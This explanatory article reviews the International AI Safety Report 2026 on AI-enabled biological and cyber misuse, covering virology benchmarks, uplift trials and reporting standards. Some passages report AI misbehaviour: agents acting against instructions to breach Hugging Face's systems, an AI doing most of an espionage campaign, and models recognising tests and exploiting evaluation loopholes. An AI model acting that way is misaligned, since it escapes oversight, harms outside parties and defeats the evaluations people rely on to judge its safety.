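# Biological and cyber misuse findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026

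## What the report is and what it found on biological and cyber misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews published evidence about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how well existing protections work. Two sections cover the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, one through cyberattacks and the other through biological and chemical weapons.

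The International AI Safety Report 2026 found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, but could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more damaging. On biological weapons, it found that leading models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, and that developers were worried enough to add safeguards. It found far less evidence about how much that knowledge would help someone build a working weapon.

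### Origin, authors and scope

The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where attending governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change served as the model, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila is a research institute in Montreal. Its founder, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, has chaired the series throughout. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025.

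Within months, the team supplemented the yearly report with two shorter Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The official announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), gave the speed of the field as the reason. The November update dealt with risk management. In it, Bengio, Zeng and Zhu (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) highlighted that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. This became a central biological finding of the full 2026 edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India.

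More than 30 people wrote the report, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, and over 100 experts contributed. Subject specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several firms commented on an assessment of their own products. The writers considered this feedback but kept full discretion over the text, and the chair has final responsibility for it. The panel gave only technical advice, so a country's nomination of a member does not mean that its government endorses each finding. The report makes no policy recommendations.

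The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. Its reasons remain unclear. The refusal may have been about the content, or it may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the country left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in the same winter. The US Department of Commerce, which was named on the 2025 edition, did not respond to a request for comment. The US absence probably matters more for the report's political standing than for its evidence, because researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley helped write it.

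The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its cyber findings include an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 but nothing from 2026.

### The terms behind the findings

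Much of the biological evidence depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a baseline such as internet search alone. An experiment that makes this comparison is called an uplift study. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people complete a laboratory exercise with the internet, and 35 out of another 100 complete it with the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group matters because a model that only repeats what a search would find adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

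Many uplift studies recruit novices, people without specialist training in the field, because the worry is that AI could help people make weapons they could never have made before. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, and even a study that came close could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They therefore use a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of growing low-risk bacteria. No trial settles how well success at a proxy task predicts success at the real one, so that remains a matter of judgement.

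For cyberattacks, the more important term is "AI agent", which means an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, so human labour limits how many intrusions a group can attempt at once. With agents, a group could attempt more.

A technology is dual-use if it can be used for both good and harm. For example, finding a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or the program's owner repair it, and models that help with virology can also help develop vaccines. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that runs only on the company's own computers.

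The report's definition of general-purpose AI also extends beyond chatbots to some biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins, or whole genomes. The report includes them because researchers can adapt such a model to many different tasks within biology.

### The evidence dilemma and the asterisk

AI systems gain new abilities within months, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

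Biological uplift studies, for example, need recruits, a suitable proxy task and care to stay within the law, and by the time their results appear, developers have usually moved on to stronger models. The authors make this complaint about the earlier trials, most of which found small effects or none. A policymaker reassured by those results would have been relying on tests of models that were no longer the best available.

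A fair objection is that the dilemma, taken alone, would justify acting on almost any fear for which evidence is missing. Which mistake is worse depends on how bad the harm could be and how hard the precaution is to undo. A developer can withdraw an unnecessary filter in a day, whereas a legal restriction on research may last for years. Each section of the report lists its evidence gaps, which gives some protection against vague alarm because readers can see how much of a worry rests on measurement and how much on inference.

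The report's reference list also uses an asterisk to mark any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half of its authors tied to one. Both misuse sections cite many of these works. In the biological section, the only uplift study to find substantial help with weapons-related proxy tasks comes from Anthropic, and the graph comparing leading models with experts on such tasks relies entirely on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the cyber section, eleven of the fourteen sources quoted in the table of attack trends have an asterisk.

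Prominent results in the report include a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could exploit) that the organisers had planted.

An asterisk does not indicate an error. Companies can observe things that outsiders cannot, such as attackers using their services or how a model behaves before it has safeguards. But they also choose what to publish, and they may want their models to look powerful, their precautions to look sufficient, or both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, makes the related criticism that developers largely design the safety tests they must pass, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share.

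### What AI can do

In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues found that AI was strongest at discovering vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. They attribute this partly to the plentiful training data for some tasks, such as finding flaws in publicly available code. Agents struggled with long operations, where they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. Most evaluations also tested single skills, so a high score was weak evidence that a system could carry out an attack from beginning to end.

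In biology, the models could explain procedures, diagnose laboratory problems and gather scattered information faster than a novice could with a search engine. They could also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. Companies were adding chat interfaces to specialised biological AI tools, which lets people with less training use them. The report found little research on how much difference these interfaces make.

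Cyber benchmarks, for all their faults, tend to measure something closer to actual harm than biological benchmarks do. A model that finds a flaw in real software has done part of an attacker's work, and anyone with the program can check the result at once. A correct answer to a virology question is advice, and someone still has to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult work by hand. Some experts cited in the report consider these barriers the main obstacle for a novice.

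### What had happened in the world

AI misuse is much better documented in cyberattacks than in biology. Sellers on underground markets offer ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. Groups with links to governments have used commercial models to study known vulnerabilities and write code. Most of this evidence comes from threat intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes attackers it has observed. In the most automated case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people intervened at a few critical decisions.

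Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Overall, AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale, and had rarely produced new kinds of attack.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also stated that, as of the end of 2025, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That statement predates an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). No criminal had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case is more an example of loss of control than of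 misuse. But it shows that agents acting against their instructions can now breach real companies' systems.

The biological section, by contrast, describes no attack or attempted attack in which AI played a part. Instead, it cites precautions taken by developers in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards. These decisions are good evidence that the companies were unsure about their models, but much weaker evidence that the models were dangerous, because the companies acted after their tests had failed to rule out danger.

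The absence of incidents is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Biological attacks are rare with or without AI, so we would expect a few years without an attack whether AI had raised the risk somewhat or not at all.

### What remained uncertain

It is hard to tell whether AI is causing more cyberattacks. If recorded attacks increase in a year when attackers adopt AI, the AI may be responsible, but defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks. Benchmarks do not resolve this, since they can overstate or understate the danger. A model's score may be inflated because it saw the test questions during training, or low because it failed at a step that a human partner could easily have handled. It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, but unlike attackers, those in sectors such as energy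 or transport need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it.

The report could not determine whether existing evaluations of AI's biological capabilities overstate or understate the actual risk. Most evaluations test one system alone, while a real project might combine several. Companies publish their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold sensitive ones, and much of what governments know about state programmes is classified. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient, which would make a small number of possible attackers more capable, or mainly helps novices, which would increase that number. These possibilities call for different precautions, and the evidence in the report does not show which is correct.

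Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, could therefore go unnoticed before release.

### What changed after January 2025

The main change in the cyberattack findings since the first edition was more evidence that attackers were using AI. AI companies had begun to report regularly, and in more detail, on attackers who used their models, so some of the apparent growth in misuse may reflect increased reporting. Models' test scores had also risen, most clearly for finding vulnerabilities.

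New benchmarks and controlled studies suggested that AI could give substantially more help with tasks related to biological weapons than the internet alone, although the report called for larger studies to confirm this. "AI co-scientists", systems that assist with research tasks such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, had rediscovered unpublished scientific findings. Developers had also begun using safeguards that they had previously only described. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out the protections that apply when a company's models reach stated capability levels.

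Bengio, the report's chair, said in an interview about it (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*) that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging. His example was the use of Anthropic's coding tool in the 2025 espionage campaign.

### The United Nations panel and the governments

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also addressed both risks in its preliminary report of July 2026. It warned of cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport and public administration. It listed biological misuse by non-state groups as an evidence gap. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise such work requires, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, including any military biological misuse.

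The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other 39 members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Governments discussed the panel's work in Geneva that July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that the European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at the working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

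## A virology test on which AI outscored most experts

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, although it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Götting and colleagues published the test in 2025. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models.

### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the test with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Many earlier science benchmarks, like exams, tested knowledge of facts from textbooks and papers. Laboratory work depends more on troubleshooting, which means deciding what to try next when an experiment fails and the evidence is ambiguous. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation wanted to measure help with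 troubleshooting and chose virology because the field is dual-use.

Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither writers nor reviewers knew each other's names. People without expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could solve. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

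SecureBio also left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work, so it does not directly measure how dangerous a model is.

For the human comparison, virologists named their areas of expertise and SecureBio gave each of them questions from those areas. Virology is a broad field, and testing specialists on methods they never use would have made the models look better by comparison. Even on questions from their own areas, the experts averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

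### The scoring rule

Both scores come from questions with several options, where an answer counts only if it selects the full set of correct ones. An expert who gets most of the options right still scores zero on that question.

This rule can turn a modest difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five options and that people judged each option independently. Someone who judged 74% of the options correctly would get all five right on about 22% of the questions (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who judged 85% correctly would score about 44%. So although o3's score was twice the experts' average, this doesn't show that it had twice their knowledge.

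The format also affects how much progress a developer appears to have made. When OpenAI released o3, it reported results from an easier version of the test that asked for a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on that version. SecureBio later tested the two models under the strict rule and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). SecureBio had not yet published its recommended scoring when OpenAI released those results, so OpenAI's choice is not evidence of bad faith.

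### What "outperformed 94%" means

The researchers compared each expert's score with o3's score on the same questions, and o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts. If an expert answered 4 of 20 questions correctly and o3 answered 9 of those 20, that would count as one win for o3, as would a lead of a single question.

Models with lower scores also did better than most of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81% of them. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about a third of the questions correctly and outperformed 75%.

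A model can therefore rank high and still give a lot of bad advice. o3 failed 56% of the questions under the strict rule, and a novice would have had little way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The percentage of experts it outscored also describes only those who took the test, not virologists in general. Bengio and colleagues wrote of "tested subject experts" in the October 2025 Key Update, but the corresponding sentence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits "tested", which would have been worth keeping.

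Each expert answered only some of the questions, so luck also affects the individual comparisons. On another of its biology tests, SecureBio found that OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

The experts' low average surprised SecureBio. Its explanation is that each official answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models learn from the writing of an entire field and seem to be good at identifying the consensus. SecureBio calls this "the wisdom of the crowd".

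If that is right, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. A virologist with a failed experiment normally shows it to several colleagues, and the SecureBio post describes its author doing this as a doctoral student. A laboratory group answering together might have scored much higher than 22.1%, but the published results include no such group. This matters less for misuse, where the greatest concern is a novice who has no colleagues to ask and would be much better off with even one average expert to consult.

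### Tacit knowledge

The test matters to the biological weapons debate mainly because it covers tacit knowledge, or hands-on know-how. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, told TIME that it includes interpreting images and unwritten knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on. He also said that many past attempts to make biological weapons failed partly because the people involved lacked the right expertise, according to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. If the need for such know-how is a barrier to making these weapons, a model that supplies it weakens that barrier.

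The main reason to think the test captures some tacit knowledge is how SecureBio selected the questions. Practitioners wrote them from experience, and non-experts could not find the answers online. SecureBio suggests that models assemble the answers from fragments scattered across papers, forums and patents. If so, much of what individual scientists regard as tacit has been written down, but no one person has read all of it.

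However, the test is good evidence about diagnosis but weak evidence about manual skill. A written test can only measure knowledge that people can put into words, such as why a batch of cells probably died. A person can read a perfect description of how to handle the next batch without contaminating it and still fail.

SecureBio anticipates a related objection, that a person must already know a great deal to ask such detailed questions, and accepts it in part. But it replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help.

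This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about asking the question. It is weaker evidence that a beginner could carry out the advice or would notice when it was wrong. SecureBio said further studies would examine whether AI improves results in real laboratories, which only experiments with human participants can determine.

None of the test participants SecureBio asked were using language models in their work, though almost all expected that a model as good as the test scores implied would make them much more productive.

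### Other biology tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also charts AI performance on several benchmarks that resemble tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Each line shows the best score that any AI system had reached by a given date, as a percentage of the experts' score. The best models approached or exceeded the experts' score on a range of the tests.

Each line on the chart shows the best score so far on one test, so a newer model that did worse than an older one would not show up. Scores are plotted as a percentage of the experts' average, so a line's height also depends on how hard the experts found the test. On this scale, o3's 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test would be about 198%, because experts averaged 22.1%. On a test where experts averaged 80%, even a perfect score would be only 125%. The chart can show whether a line has crossed 100%, but comparing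 how far different lines have risen above it would be a mistake.

### The reporting problem and the STREAM standard

The chart relies on developers' own documents, so outsiders can check its scores only against what those documents include. Developers usually release a "model report", also called a system card, that describes their safety tests on a new model, but many of these reports leave out basic details of how the tests worked. Readers then cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the ability, that the testers did not bring out its full ability, or that its safeguards were blocking answers.

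McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. The 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how the testers prompted the model, the results, the human baseline, and the developer's conclusions. A developer may withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, so people who design such tests helped write the standard.

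STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice laboratory test on which human novices score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model could not troubleshoot like an expert, because picking an answer is much easier than helping with real work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that it could.

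Knowledge tests are therefore better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. Once models outscore the experts, developers can no longer use the tests to rule the danger out, which is one reason the tests mattered in their release decisions in 2025.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed available. At least one company had partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in their overall comparison. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons too briefly for readers to tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

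Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the virology test. Google gave margins of error but no expert scores, while the other two gave expert scores but no labelled margins of error. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the experts took the virology test in its strict format and Gemini took it in the easier one.

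STREAM grades only the reporting. A company could describe a badly designed test in full and meet every criterion.

### Scores in late 2026

The first model to outscore the median expert on the virology test was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, well before o3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to outscore every expert who had taken the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, scoring 52.0% in SecureBio's April 2026 assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

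SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports the latest result, a score of about 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar score, and SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. Percentile rank among experts, the figure o3 became known for, no longer separates the top models, because scores of 52% and 61% are both higher than every expert's. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve through shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts do not account for much of its score on the original.

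These scores measure what the model can do without some of its protections. SecureBio tested a variant with its classifiers switched off. These are separate models that block harmful requests or answers. SecureBio also excluded any questions the model refused, which can distort comparisons. In the April tests, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a set of questions about high-concern pathogens, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of them.

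Progress is also less even than the virology scores suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on the pathogen questions but worse on a test of molecular biology methods and on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio saw no clear jump in the model's biological capabilities.

Developers still use question-and-answer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists a virology troubleshooting test in the multiple-answer format that the o3 report lacked. But newer tests more closely resemble laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that images chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than what researchers see at the bench.

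Another difficulty is that experts write the answer keys. During the original study, SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it began to wonder how to measure models once experts are no longer a reliable standard. One of OpenAI's newer tests avoids this problem by using unpublished experimental results as the answer key. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how the model estimates the probability that an experiment, which has already been run, will support a hypothesis. The test so far uses only 21 results from seven academics, which is a small base for any conclusion.

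## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out biological work

People can do much better at written or computer-based biological tasks with AI than with the internet alone. But in the largest laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many beginners finished the work. That trial was published on 18 February 2026, fifteen days after the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which based its claims about uplift on written exercises.

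### How an uplift study works

An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with AI or a control group without it. If volunteers could choose, the most skilled might pick the AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or the volunteers' own ability explained their better results. The control group has internet access because anyone planning an attack would have it too.

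Graders should be blind to which group produced the work, because a grader who expects AI to help might score the AI group generously. But the volunteers always know whether they have a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try. Careful researchers also register their main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick the most striking of many comparisons afterwards.

Legal limits on weapons research confine uplift studies to proxy tasks rather than actual weapons work. Bengio and colleagues warn that even publishing a study's results could break a treaty or national security law.

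Publishing the results is also dangerous, since a detailed account of where AI helped most would show attackers how to use it. Researchers therefore keep some of their materials secret. For the study in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), specialists built each written task around a different organism and process, partly to limit what any participant would learn. OpenAI also withheld the task list and marking scheme. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to repeat a study or judge how closely its tasks match real biological work.

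Bengio and colleagues describe these trials as rare and expensive. But GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the 2026 laboratory trial, argues that skilled staff, especially people who can manage the operation, are harder to find than money. The essay recommends a new trial about every six months, because rigorous long studies do not fit companies' release schedules. Companies were far from that pace in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial.

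### The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest trials. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked small teams to play attackers and write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work no more than 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans for feasibility.

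The plans written with AI were not significantly better, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was on each team. With so few teams, one gifted member could determine the result of a comparison. The teams also used models with their ordinary safeguards on, so the trial measured the help a public product would give, which may be less than the models could give.

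OpenAI published its own trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use the company's GPT-4 model as well as the internet. Participants worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and specialists graded the answers blind.

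On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Answers written with GPT-4 also scored somewhat higher for completeness, though OpenAI noted that models tend to write at length, while people searching the internet do not write down every relevant detail they find.

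A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI had no effect. OpenAI's study had about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could have detected only very large effects, as the company pointed out. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both organisations may have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, studied only whether AI helps people write a plan, but presented its result as a finding about the risk of an attack.

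### Anthropic's planning trial

Bengio and colleagues relied on a trial by Anthropic when they wrote that AI had given "substantial assistance" with weapons-related proxy tasks. Anthropic ran the trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4, and a third also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic does not mention random assignment or blind grading in its description of the trial.

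The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. There are two simple ways to express the uplift for Opus 4:

- As a ratio, it is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5.
- As a difference, it is 63 − 25, or 38 percentage points.

For Sonnet 4, the ratio is about 1.7 and the difference is 17 points. Anthropic reports ratios of 2.53 and 1.70, presumably because it calculated them before rounding the averages.

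Both figures for Opus 4 are uncertain, but Anthropic does not define the "±", so the size of the uncertainty is unclear. The ranges below assume that it marks a 95% confidence interval, which would capture the true average in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Errors in two independent averages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin on the difference is √(13² + 13²), or about 18 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 56 points, and a similar calculation puts the ratio between roughly 1.4 and 4.4. For Sonnet 4, the difference could be anywhere from about zero to 34 points, so the trial could not confirm that this model helped.

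If the "±" instead describes the spread of individual participants' scores, the averages are more reliable. With nine people per group, the difference for Opus 4 would be between about 25 and 51 points, and the ratio between about 1.7 and 3.7. On either reading, Opus 4 very probably helped people write higher-scoring plans, but the trial doesn't show whether it raised their scores a little under twofold or more than threefold.

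Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The measured ratio of 2.53 was below that limit, but both ranges above extend past it. If one member of the nine-person control group had scored 23 points lower, the ratio would have exceeded 2.8. Anthropic was right to treat the result as inconclusive, and it released Opus 4 with additional safeguards.

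The company had also decided that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached that threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. A general weakness of ratios is that they depend heavily on the control group's score, which is uncertain in a small trial.

A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success, because every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic itself regards written trials as much weaker evidence than real-world performance, which also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It is fair to call Opus 4's help with the written exercise "substantial", but the trial cannot support a much stronger claim.

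### The Active Site laboratory trial

Bengio and colleagues mentioned another trial whose results had not yet been reported, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Because the pilot was too small to be conclusive, Anthropic co-sponsored this much larger trial through the Forum.

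The nonprofit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the study. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Active Site blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI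 summaries above search results.

The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. It told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

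The preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

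The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Active Site chose its sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large benefit the researchers had planned for, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

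Other results weakly suggest a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The gap became significant when Hong and colleagues included only participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but they did not correct for running several such comparisons, so one significant result is not very surprising.

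The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a person who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, mid-2025 models probably helped these beginners a little without transforming what they could do.

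### Why the help was smaller than test scores suggested

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's organisers, who wanted to know whether models that outscored virologists at troubleshooting could also give a beginner practical help.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can interpret photographs of an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because people learn delicate tasks better by watching them than by reading about them.

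The models also made mistakes, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lacked the knowledge to notice them or to ask useful follow-up questions. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users on the one task where the researchers could check this. This is some evidence that using the models too little was not the only reason participants failed, though they may have used them badly.

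GovAI acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory, supplies and separate, simplified tasks, so participants did not face some problems that a real attacker would. But they also could not study between sessions or ask other people for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The models they used are now more than a year old.

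Forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents also considered a future repeat of the trial that found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several barriers.

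### Other trials in 2026

A second trial from February 2026, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had a very different result. Novices worked on biology questions and coding tasks at a computer, and got more than 17% right with AI, compared with about 5% without it.

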